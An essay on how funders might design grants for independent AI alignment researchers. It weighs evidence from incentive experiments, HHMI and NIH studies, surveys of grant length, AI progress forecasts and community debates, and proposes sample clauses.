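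In a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by funding many projects and dropping the unpromising ones early. Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, points out that the model assumes the projects already exist. Researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing how long a funder will wait, so a funder known for stopping early may never see proposals for slow projects.

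### A laboratory test with random assignment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the model's predictions on people. Participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it required a very different lemonade at a lower price, so someone who moved there without changing the recipe would do badly at first.

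Ederer and Manso assigned participants at random to five pay schemes:

| Pay scheme | Early choices outside the business district | People at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 51% | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten periods only | 82% | 80% |
| As above, but low early profits end the session | 47% | 45% |
| As above, with a severance payment | 59% | 65% |

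Paying only for later profits worked best, as the model predicts. Adding a threat of termination removed nearly all of the benefit. Participants could avoid termination by earning 800 francs (about $8) in the first ten periods, which was possible without leaving the business district. Ederer and Manso note that the harm from the threat depends on the target being reachable that way. A grant milestone that ordinary work can meet, such as one conference paper a year, would probably push researchers toward ordinary work in the same way.

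The severance payment of 250 francs seems to have reversed about half of the loss caused by the threat of termination, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the final column leaves out people whose sessions ended early. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location at the halfway point, the advantage of severance over termination alone was not statistically significant. Severance did make people more willing to explore in the first place, but that effect was only just significant.

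The fixed wage most closely resembles a stipend with no review and no prospect of more money. Participants on it spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 for those paid for later profits, and 55% kept careful records, compared with 82%. Several said afterwards that they had tried to do as little as possible. They were still more likely to find the school than participants who earned a share of all their profits, though this difference was only marginally significant. Some fixed-wage participants worked hard for no extra money, and alignment researchers may well be more like them, because they mostly care about the problem.

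In another version, participants saw two pay schemes and rolled a die to decide which they got, so that the scheme itself would be less likely to hint at whether to explore. Of those paid for later profits, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those paid for all profits.

Ederer and Manso also ran a two-period game much like the worked example. Thirty people could stay at home or look for gold on one of two mountains, one that yielded gold half the time and another that either always or never did. When the second mountain had a 35% chance of always yielding gold, 24 people tried it first if they earned a share of only the second period's gold, compared with nine if they earned a share of the gold from both periods. On a fixed wage, 25 stayed at home.

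But when that chance was only 5%, more than half the participants paid for later results did nothing in the first period, and the person paying them would have earned about a fifth less than with ordinary performance pay. The game did not allow for a rare success being worth far more than an ordinary one, as a hits-based funder expects. Still, a researcher who doubts the agenda may do little work under a tolerant grant, so the funder should check that the applicant believes in the agenda.

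These sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average in the lemonade version. Participants learned their profits after every period. An alignment researcher may wait years for a result and then find that experts disagree about what it means.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real careers comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that appointed them for five years at a time and gave them wide freedom to choose their projects. The first review was lenient, and reviewers reportedly cared more about whether a scientist had taken on new and uncertain work than about achievements. The second depended much more on performance. A scientist who failed a review got two more years of reduced support.

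Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and deliverables agreed in advance, and were hard to renew after a project failed.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues adjusted the comparison in two ways. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the people HHMI appointed. They also used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the appointment date. A constant gap between the groups, such as two more papers a year, would therefore not affect the result.

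In the preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers among the top 1% most cited by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Their papers used more novel keywords and were cited by a wider range of journals.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the extra flops as a sign that investigators took more risks, since a funder that merely picked brilliant people should not get more bad papers. But total output rose by 39%, so flops made up about the same share of papers as before. The number of top papers rose much faster than total output, which is better evidence that the work itself changed.

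Nintil was not convinced that the appointment caused an effect this large. The 96% estimate comes from a version of the method that Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. A simpler difference-in-differences calculation gives 43%. HHMI investigators already had, on average, 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners before their appointments, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers.

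The main problem is selection. HHMI interviewed its candidates and presumably noticed things that publication counts don't show. The statistical model of who got appointed explained only 16% of the variation. Nintil compares the prize winners to fund managers who have had five good years. Some are skilled and others lucky, and they look the same until the lucky ones' results decline. If HHMI was good at spotting the skilled ones, its investigators would have done better whatever the grant terms.

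HHMI still picks its investigators from a small elite. GEN's *HHMI names 26 new investigators while investing 300m in their work* describes a competition that drew nearly 1,000 eligible scientists. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program*, complained that the vast majority of investigators had trained in another investigator's lab.

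Funding also differs, since an appointment now brings about $11 million over seven years, including full salary. The NIH's Pioneer Award, which Nintil also discusses, gives selected scientists five years of generous and fairly unrestricted funding. Experts rated the best papers of 35 Pioneers well above those of similar scientists on standard NIH grants, but spending the same money on randomly chosen standard grants would have produced about twice as many papers. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs might accept fewer papers, but it can't attribute the better ones to tolerance of failure alone.

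Prestige probably helped as well. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison group, which suggests that ambitious students sought them out. Investigators also had tenured or tenure-track posts to fall back on, and HHMI now requires at least seven years in an independent faculty position. An independent alignment researcher has neither that prestige nor a faculty post, so the same grant terms would have to provide all of the security.

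The contrast in grant length may also be overstated. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that the NIH's main research grant typically lasts three years, but Nintil found that fewer than 10% of these grants were that short. The three-year figure seems to come from pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that HHMI's whole package helped good scientists do more ambitious work, but poor evidence for any single term in it. The lemonade experiment isolates the effect of the pay scheme much better, but in a far less realistic setting. The effect was in the same direction in both studies, but a funder has little basis for predicting its size in alignment.

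### Clauses for an alignment grant

The following wording is a starting point for a two-year grant. The durations are placeholders, and a lawyer should check the final text.

| Clause | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed pay | We will pay the full grant for 24 months, whatever the results. We may stop early only for fraud, serious misconduct, or if you stop doing the work. |
| Freedom to switch | You may drop this agenda at any time and spend the remaining months on other alignment research. Please send us a page explaining why. |
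| First review | After 12 months we will ask what you tried, what you learned and what you plan to do next. Poor results will not count against you. |
| Feedback | Within four weeks of each review, someone who knows the area will send you written comments. |
| Work record | You will keep dated notes, code and failed attempts, and show them to us at each review. |
| Later reward | After 22 months we will judge your results as well as your work. If both are strong, we will offer three more years and money for an assistant. |
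| Phase-down | If we do not renew the grant, we will pay you for six more months. This period starts when the grant ends or when we tell you our decision, whichever is later. |
| Reserve | We have set aside the money for the full grant and the phase-down. |

Guaranteed pay needs to come with the freedom to switch projects. In the worked example, exploring beats the known method only if the researcher keeps the second period and can use it for something else. Guaranteeing two years of pay for one named project removes the financial risk, but a researcher whose idea fails in month five will have nothing useful to do until month 24.

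The guarantee should not cover idleness, so the funder needs the work record and has to read it. A researcher whose agenda failed can show a year of failed proofs or experiments with null results, which would be hard to fake without doing the work. Keeping this record also takes much less time than preparing a paper for publication.

A small fund is most likely to leave out the clause promising a later reward, because it costs the most. Without that reward and useful feedback, the grant works like the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment. There is no company to sell, so the reward has to be something the funder controls, such as a longer grant, a bigger budget or the freedom to hire. A fund that cannot afford this could ask a larger one to agree in advance to consider its best grantees. A fund with no such arrangement should tell applicants, so that they do not take the first grant expecting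 a second.

Feedback is hard to provide because the few people who can judge an unusual framing often favor a rival one. The funder should name the reviewer before the grant starts, let the applicant object, and ask for comments that would help the researcher decide whether to continue. A comment such as "The second assumption fails for agents that can copy themselves" helps with that decision more than "promising but speculative" does.

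The phase-down follows HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*, which generally gives an investigator a two-year, non-renewable phase-out after an unsuccessful review. The phase-out starts at the end of the current term or on the first day of the month after the review, whichever is later, so a slow review does not shorten it. Few alignment funds could afford two years, but even a shorter period would give the researcher an exit grant to count on from the start.

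The reserve makes the other promises believable. A new fund has no record of keeping its word, and an established one may close or lose its main donor. If the fund deposits the money with a separate organization that must pay unless one of the stated exceptions applies, it can't withdraw the grant after a bad first year. It also can't give that money to a better applicant who applies later, which is a good reason to make fewer grants on these terms.

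## Choosing how long to fund someone

A promise to keep paying a researcher after a failure protects them only for the period it covers. The sample clauses guarantee two years, which is longer than almost any funding a newcomer to alignment research could apply for in 2026.

### Terms on offer in 2026

MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in AI alignment, security and governance, held its autumn fellowship from September 28 to December 4. Anthropic's fellowships last four months, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from mid-September to early February. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) also lists a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

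| Program | Length | What it provides | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS autumn fellowship | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and computing | Research with a mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend and about $15,000 a month of computing | A public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Stipend and computing | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |
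| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Pay | Research by experienced technical leaders |
| Open Philanthropy career-transition grants | Usually under a year | Money for study, internships or exploration | A move into paid work |
| UK Alignment Project | No standard length given | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment research in many disciplines |
| Doctoral funding | Several years | Money for graduate study | A thesis with a supervisor |

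The entry for career-transition grants is based on a staff member's description from before the foundation changed its name, so current terms may differ. The Alignment Project is closed to applications, and the UK AI Security Institute thought a similar program was unlikely to run in 2026.

The short fellowships seem to serve their purpose well. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's program since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from it, and over 35% later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. But fellows choose among project ideas pitched by Anthropic's mentors. A researcher with an unconventional framing would need to find a mentor who shares it, then produce something that outsiders can recognize within a few months.

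A doctorate gives a researcher enough time, but they still need to find a sympathetic supervisor. One alignment researcher doubted that an existing doctoral fellowship in the field would help people with unusual ideas, because its listed professors seemed unlikely to support such work.

### What a short grant does to the work

Suppose a serious application takes a month to write and the next funder takes three months to decide. A researcher who wants no gap in pay then needs results to show four months before the current grant ends.

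| Length of grant | Share of the grant spent on one application | Time available to get results |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 2 months |
| 1 year | 8% | 8 months |
| 2 years | 4% | 20 months |
| 3 years | 3% | 32 months |

On a six-month grant, the researcher has to submit the next application at the halfway point and start writing it a month earlier. Few people could test a new theory of agency in two months, so a sensible researcher picks a question with a quick answer.

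Three months is a realistic wait for a funding decision. OpenAI closed applications for its fellowship on May 3 and promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, almost 12 weeks later. The fellowship started 19 weeks after the deadline and lasts less than 21 weeks, so the wait for it to start is nearly as long as the fellowship itself. Spending a month writing an application is closer to a worst case. MATS estimates that its application takes one to two hours, although its deadline was still 16 weeks before the program started.

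A funder can reduce much of the damage by answering applications faster, without spending more on grants. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund once said its median response time was about four weeks. If every funder answered that quickly, the researcher on a six-month grant would have four months to get results instead of two.

Faster answers don't reduce the risk of refusal, which builds up with each renewal. Two years of work on six-month grants requires three renewals. If each has an 80% chance of success (an illustrative figure), the researcher has a 51% chance of being funded for the full two years. At 90%, the chance is 73%. Each renewal can also be delayed, and delays of this kind pushed biomedical staff out of their jobs.

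### More people or more time

Short grants let a funder try more people. At $60,000 a year, $1.2 million funds 40 six-month trials or 10 two-year awards. If 5% of applicants are exceptional and the funder cannot tell which, a group of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one, compared with 40% for a group of 10.

A participant in an online discussion of grant lengths argued similarly that a funder that commits $300,000 to one senior person for three years cannot give the second and third years' money to a better newcomer. The participant also thought that the places with the most job security, such as government and universities, were the least productive per person. Others disputed that, and one former grantee said insecurity was a huge reason they gave up grant-funded work. A funder that offers only short grants will not get applications from people who need more security, so the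 40 people in its trials may come from a weaker or at least narrower pool.

A funder that spends the whole $1.2 million on trials may find an exceptional researcher and have no money left to keep funding that person.

### A dispute over early-career grants

Alignment researchers argued about these choices in another online discussion, before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. The person who started it urged grantmakers to fund talented young researchers and ask few questions. Someone who had benefited from early-career support replied that funders had already tried this many times and it had not yet led to field-changing research. They gave the example of MATS, where many participants had received grants to continue their work afterwards and relatively little seemed to have resulted. They saw this as slight evidence against such grants and wanted funders to set a higher bar,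 but not to stop making them.

A third participant thought most of these grants had not been a proper test. This person proposed funding an initial period of exploration for at least two years, with fewer required outputs, and continuing to support people whose thinking was developing well. The skeptic agreed that this would be a great program, but considered it a different policy from the one that had given disappointing results.

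If a six-month grant leaves only two months to get results, a long list of disappointing six-month grants is little evidence of what the same people could do in two years. It is also no evidence that two years would have been enough.

Another participant advised applicants not to quit a job for one year of funding, because a career change usually takes longer and the second year might depend on the funder's political priorities. The participant suggested that they try to negotiate two or three years, or find another funder to guarantee an extra year or two, and that they largely discount informal assurances of later support. The same comments made wider criticisms of Open Philanthropy, which should be read with caution because the participant's own organization could no longer get money from the foundation. The advice about length holds up without those criticisms, since a funder can change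 its mind for many reasons.

An Open Philanthropy staff member defended short grants and guessed that most career-transition grantees found paid work within a year. Most grantees seemed to understand that the grants were one-off, and the team sometimes told independent researchers that renewal was unlikely. The critic accepted that much of this funding could be short-term, but replied that few organizations had money to sponsor good work.

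Each position makes sense for a different kind of grantee. A programmer who needs eight months to learn how to run safety experiments can take a one-off grant and then apply for jobs that already exist. Someone developing an unconventional framing may have no employer to apply to when the money runs out, even if the funder was honest that the grant would not be renewed.

### A survey experiment on longer grants

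The most direct evidence on grant length comes from Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, who surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 major American research institutions. They asked each to imagine an unexpected grant that they could spend on any research. A computer set its size at random between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five:

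| Change | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Be more accurate or reliable | 17% |

Because the grant terms were assigned at random, a difference between the answers of people with long and short grants should reflect the length itself. On average, longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects. But each doubling of grant length raised tenured professors' willingness to take risks by about 7 percentage points more than it did for untenured professors. Myers and Tham concluded that length encourages risk only among people who already have job security, or the reputation and resources that come with it. One possible reason is that a slightly longer grant doesn't change when untenured professors face a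 tenure decision.

Longer grants also made professors less concerned with speed, whether or not they had tenure. Larger grants made them more inclined to expand existing projects. Larger grants may also have drawn them away from new directions, although that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If that effect is real, a funder who wants new directions may do better with a long, modest grant than with a large one.

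All of these effects were small. Myers and Tham calculated that realistic changes in terms, of about 15% to 30%, would alter the chance of choosing a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points. One of their examples was a program the NIH introduced in 2015, with grants about 30% longer than its standard ones but 10% to 20% smaller in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared having to lay people off.

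In a second thought experiment, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice between a shorter grant of a stated amount and a longer one. The professors stated how much money the longer grant would need to provide to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant to a researcher is proportional to

*A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

where *A* is the amount and *D* the number of years. The closer γ is to 1, the more the researcher cares about money relative to time. They estimated γ at about 0.8, which means that professors would give up around $50,000 of an average grant of about $780,000 for one more year. In percentage terms, an increase in money was worth nearly four times as much to them as the same increase in time.

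These choices were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the people who received the email completed the survey. Myers and Tham checked for some obvious problems. They found that the salaries professors reported were mostly close to the public figures, where those existed, and that respondents worked at institutions with similar research funding to nonrespondents. They also randomly varied the reminders and rewards to test whether reluctant respondents had different preferences, and found little sign that they did.

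### Researchers with no post at all

The survey does not show that longer grants to independent alignment researchers are poor value for funders, because it covered different people and different grants. The shortest grant anyone in the survey considered was two years. Extending a grant from six months to two years is a fourfold increase, far outside the 15% to 30% range.

The professors also had salaries averaging about $157,000, of which only about $25,000 came from grants and similar sources. For most of them, an extra year of a grant meant another year to spend money on assistants, equipment and travel, whereas for an independent researcher it means another year of income. According to the formula, a professor would value a one-year grant of $143,000 as much as a two-year grant of $120,000. An independent researcher who has to pay rent in the second year may value the two very differently.

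Myers and Tham's model partly supports this. It predicts that researchers will care more about the length of a grant if they dislike risk, have trouble raising money elsewhere or do work that needs little equipment, and the survey answers fitted those predictions. Independent theorists often fit all three descriptions. But the model also predicts that people who pay themselves out of their grants will care less about length.

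The finding about tenure is more worrying. If people take risks only when they have something to fall back on, a two-year grant may not persuade an independent researcher to take them either. The researcher has no tenure committee to satisfy, but will have to satisfy an employer or another funder when the grant ends. A longer grant postpones this problem. A funder who wants riskier work should therefore offer a long grant, some pay after it ends, and a renewal decision that does not depend on how many papers the researcher has published.

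The length of a grant may matter most because it affects who applies, as Myers and Tham suggest for grants in general. A parent with a mortgage might take a two-year grant but not consider a six-month one, however well it pays.

Few funders have tried making small grants that last many years. Among 222,041 grants to the surveyed institutions between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. A theorist who needed $60,000 a year for seven years would be asking for $420,000. That total is ordinary in American science, but spreading it over seven years is very unusual. The Howard Hughes investigators also have seven years, but with a far larger budget.

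### The argument from fast AI progress

The strongest current argument against long grants is that AI may change too much while they last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured progress by time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

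At that rate, the time horizon would roughly triple during a six-month grant and grow about a hundredfold during a two-year one. Models could then complete tasks that take a person about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This is an extrapolation, but the trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the forecast by only about four months.

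AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). He added that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but considers it far from inevitable that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence.

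A funder who takes this seriously could object to a two-year grant because the results might arrive too late to influence the systems that matter, or because a model might be able to do the same work in a few days by the time the researcher finishes. Even the person who proposed two-year exploration grants in the online discussion thought most of the money would be better spent on delaying advanced AI, because alignment was too hard.

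A funder can estimate how much the risk of lateness reduces the value of a long grant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that any result arriving after the first year comes too late. A two-year agenda then loses half its expected value, but it is still the better choice if, without that risk, it would be worth more than twice as much as the short projects the same money could buy. At a 90% chance, it would need to be worth more than ten times as much. Hits-based funders already look for grants with payoffs that large, but they should be able to explain why this agenda is one of them.

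The second objection depends on what kind of work AI takes over. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests that required judgment. In one, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and in the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction. An unconventional framing starts with that kind of choice. But models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so people's advantage may not last through a long grant.

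Long grants also allow for slow projects that researchers would never propose to an impatient funder. If every funder decided that only the next six months matter, the field would be betting on a short timeline and would have few alternatives if progress slowed or if quick methods all failed for the same reason.

Fast AI progress weakens the case for long research plans more than the case for long-term funding. A researcher with two years of guaranteed income and permission to change agenda can drop a question once an AI model answers it, or use the model to attempt something that was previously out of reach. That permission becomes more useful as AI progress speeds up, so a funder worried about timelines should insist on including it before shortening the grant.

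### When the funder disappears first

Short grants that may be renewed give a researcher less security than one long grant, because the funder can close before renewing them. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, offered six-month trials at 70% pay with the prospect of further support, but it closed in 2026.

The fund's managers explained their decision to leave in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They wanted to do other work that seemed more valuable, and unusual grants, including those to individuals, created legal complications for the charity that housed the fund. The fund still had money, and they set aside about $2.8 million of it for existing applications and other projects. The remaining quarter went to the Transformative AI Fund.

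With permission, the managers shared nearly all outstanding applications with Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders choose projects together, and they continued to consider applications themselves. But they announced no arrangement for current grantees who were counting on a renewal. Those grantees could apply to the new fund, but its staff had made them no promises.

The fund's name was retired partly because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and a new team would not yet have earned that reputation. An informal promise of renewal also depends on particular people. The grantmaker has to remember the conversation and still have the authority to act on it, and the grantee can't hold a successor to the promise.

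A researcher whose second year depends on new donations from AI wealth also carries market risk. Chen asked people with relevant experience how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher.

The reserve in the sample clauses guards against both risks, but many small funds will find it difficult to hold one. They raise money one year at a time, and some donors complain if a fund keeps it longer. Such a fund can explain to donors that the reserved money is already committed, or make half as many grants. If it can do neither, it should describe the grant as one year long so the researcher can plan accordingly.

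### A short trial, then a long award

A funder can get some of the benefits of both lengths by starting with short trials and giving the best participants a long award. The trials use up money, though, so the funder can afford fewer long awards. With $1.2 million and pay of $60,000 a year, the choices might look like this:

| Design | Trials | Two-year awards | How much better than chance the selection must be |
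|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 10 | – |
| Three-month trial | 24 | 7 | 1.4 times |
| Six-month trial | 20 | 5 | 2 times |

The final column shows what it takes for trials to match 10 two-year awards made without them, assuming the trials themselves produce nothing useful. Suppose that 20% of applicants would do valuable work with two years of funding. Ten awards made without a trial would find two such people on average. A set of 20 six-month trials would include four on average, but the funder could keep only five people. If the trials revealed nothing about who would do valuable work, those five would include one such person on average. To match the awards made without a trial, the funder would have to keep two of the four.

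Six months may be enough to see whether someone works hard, reasons clearly and notices problems with their own ideas, but it is rarely enough to tell whether an unconventional framing is correct. The funder should therefore look at how the researcher's thinking has developed and ignore whether the first method worked. A trial period that rewards early success would also bring back the threat of termination that discouraged exploration in the lemonade experiment.

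Someone who has already spent a year on the agenda, or whose notes and code show the same qualities, can skip the trial. A fellowship such as MATS can sometimes replace it, but good work on a mentor's project is better evidence of general research skill than of the person's own framing.

Trials also have critics. One commenter on grantmaking in the effective altruism community objected to funders who give too little money "to see how it goes" and are then disappointed. This is a good reason to pay a full salary during the trial and to test only what can be learned in a few months. In *The False Hope of Pilot Grants in a Politicized Era*, Shafer and Aswani (2026) warn that funding cuts and political interference have made large federal grants in the United States much less certain. Young academics there have long used small pilot grants to prepare for these larger ones. The warning applies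 to any trial whose follow-on money does not yet exist.

The funder should reserve the $600,000 for the five long awards before the six-month trials begin, and tell all 20 participants that five will continue. With a 25% chance of continuing, most people should ask their employer for leave instead of resigning. The funder should decide during the sixth month, using notes the researcher already keeps, so that nobody has to stop work to write an application. If the decision is late, the funder should keep paying participants until it is made, which costs $5,000 a month per person.

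Researchers who continue after the trial would get the two-year grant in the sample clauses, where the only review that affects funding comes at month 22. By then they would have worked for 28 months, including the trial, whereas a six-month grant allows only two months of work before the next application.

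## Selecting and renewing researchers without demanding quick papers

A two-year grant only postpones the next funding decision. A researcher who expects that decision to depend on papers will spend much of the two years writing them, even if the funder has agreed to tolerate early failure. To avoid this, a funder needs something other than papers to judge and people able to judge it.

### Where the demand for papers comes from

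Reviewers have little time for each application. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Commons, a platform that received most of the Long-Term Future Fund's outstanding applications and is meant to attract thousands of applications. In its launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka advises donors who want to pick projects themselves to set aside about 50 hours per funding round. A donor who tried to read 1,000 applications in that time would have three minutes for each, which is enough to see where someone has published but not to follow a new argument about agency.

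The large fellowships do not require papers from applicants. Anthropic tells them that they need no published work, and OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials. The pressure comes later. OpenAI expects a substantial output by the end of the program, and Anthropic reports the share of fellows who have published. Both practices are reasonable for programs that teach people to finish experiments, but a publication rate gives a paper on a minor question the same weight as one on an important question. It also records no result for a fellow who spent four months learning that an idea could not work and published nothing.

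Employers and later funders look at the same record. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), an essay about what the field rewards, one person thought that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to keep grinding out papers for too long. They still considered one good paper well worth having, because it shows ability and helps with the next application. They had stopped doing this six months earlier and were much happier, but would have stopped sooner if their short grants hadn't required visible progress.

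### Risk and renewal at the NIH

The best measurements of how risky work fares at renewal come from biomedicine. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant cycles that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2015. A cycle lasts until the money runs out or the NIH renews the grant after a new competitive review. All the grants were of the standard type that most American biomedical laboratories depend on, and 45% of the cycles ended in renewal.

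Scientists do not agree on how to measure risk, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all calculated from the papers each grant produced. The table shows differences in renewal rates, in percentage points, after adjusting for factors such as the investigator's age, citations, and earlier funding, as well as the institution and review panel.

| Measure | A grant scores high if | Safest tenth compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth compared with the middle | Gap between safest and riskiest |
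|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Its most and least cited papers are far apart | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its work but not the work it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Its combinations of topics are new to that scientist | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Its combinations of topics do not appear in other funded proposals in the same area | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

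On every measure, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost. For disruption, most of the gap between safe and risky grants came from the safe grants' gain, and the most disruptive grants did better than slightly less disruptive ones.

These gaps can compound over a career. On the first measure, renewal rates work out at roughly 51% for the safest tenth of grants and 42% for the riskiest tenth. If those rates held at each renewal, 26% of the safest grants would be renewed twice in a row, compared with 18% of the riskiest. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty shrank at later renewals.

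Scientists who changed direction were penalized about as much when they had proposed the change in their original application as when they had not. A funder's permission to switch agendas protects grantees only if the people who decide on renewal also respect it.

On most measures the penalty was larger for scientists on their first major grant and smaller for members of the national academies, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Azoulay and Greenblatt think newcomers should face the smaller penalty, because reviewers know least about what their projects might be worth and so have the most to learn by letting them continue. An independent alignment researcher with few papers is in much the same position.

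More novel grants, by contrast, had higher renewal rates, and the increase was about as large as the decrease associated with risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by how many of a grant's keyword pairs had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years.

An idea can be new without being hard to test. Most doctors were skeptical when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but the two could look for the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to see what would happen. Scientists gain status from originality and funders have a duty to support new ideas, so both have reason to prefer novelty that is fairly safe. In alignment, a benchmark for a newly discovered behavior in language models would be novel and fairly safe, while a third year spent on an old question about the mathematics of goals would be risky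 and might not look novel.

The study is observational, and Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. For example, weaker scientists may produce more erratic work in ways that the adjustments miss. The data also show only who got renewals, not who applied for them. But the sample excludes grants that produced no papers and proposals that the NIH rejected at the start, so the true penalty could be larger.

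The study also doesn't settle whether the penalty is too large. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, which Azoulay and Greenblatt take as a sign that reviewers had held them to a higher standard. But risky work might attract more patent citations on average even if reviewers had held all grants to the same standard. For extreme outcomes, the result also reversed after adjusting for earlier productivity.

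### Do alignment researchers drift toward easy problems?

Wentworth thinks a similar process has shaped alignment research as a whole, and illustrates it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when its overseers cannot check. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

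Everyone in this story behaves sensibly, but if it happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on whatever gives quick results. Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. He also thinks that a newcomer who sees no way into a hard problem flinches, turning back to an easier one within seconds and finding a justification later.

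Wentworth assumed that most researchers were working on the wrong things, and many readers disagreed. One critic argued that much of this was sensible prioritization, since researchers should prefer problems on which they can make progress, and that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of people in MATS. Another commenter asked whether people really flinch from difficulties, given that describing a new one tends to earn respect. Someone replied that researchers used to admit openly that they did. One person who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety said the vast majority were doing comfortable work. Nobody in the discussion had counts to support these impressions.

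Another objection was that a stubborn researcher can spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong. The commenter guessed that such persistence had done as much harm as the pull of easy problems, and noted that many leading agendas from 2018 had made little progress.

Leo Gao compared alignment to the history of language models. For years, experts in older methods wrongly dismissed neural networks as shallow imitation. Gao also recalled that many academics paid little attention to the papers that now look most important, including the GPT-2 paper, when they came out. This history supports Wentworth's worry about rewards, but it also gives reason to doubt anyone's judgment about which work is shallow.

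In a related argument about problems rather than output, Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably would not release an AI system while it remained unsolved. Solving such a problem may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for obscure problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai expects funders to overlook the obscure problems too.

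Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler." Others asked for examples, and one suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Dai responded with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list that includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints.

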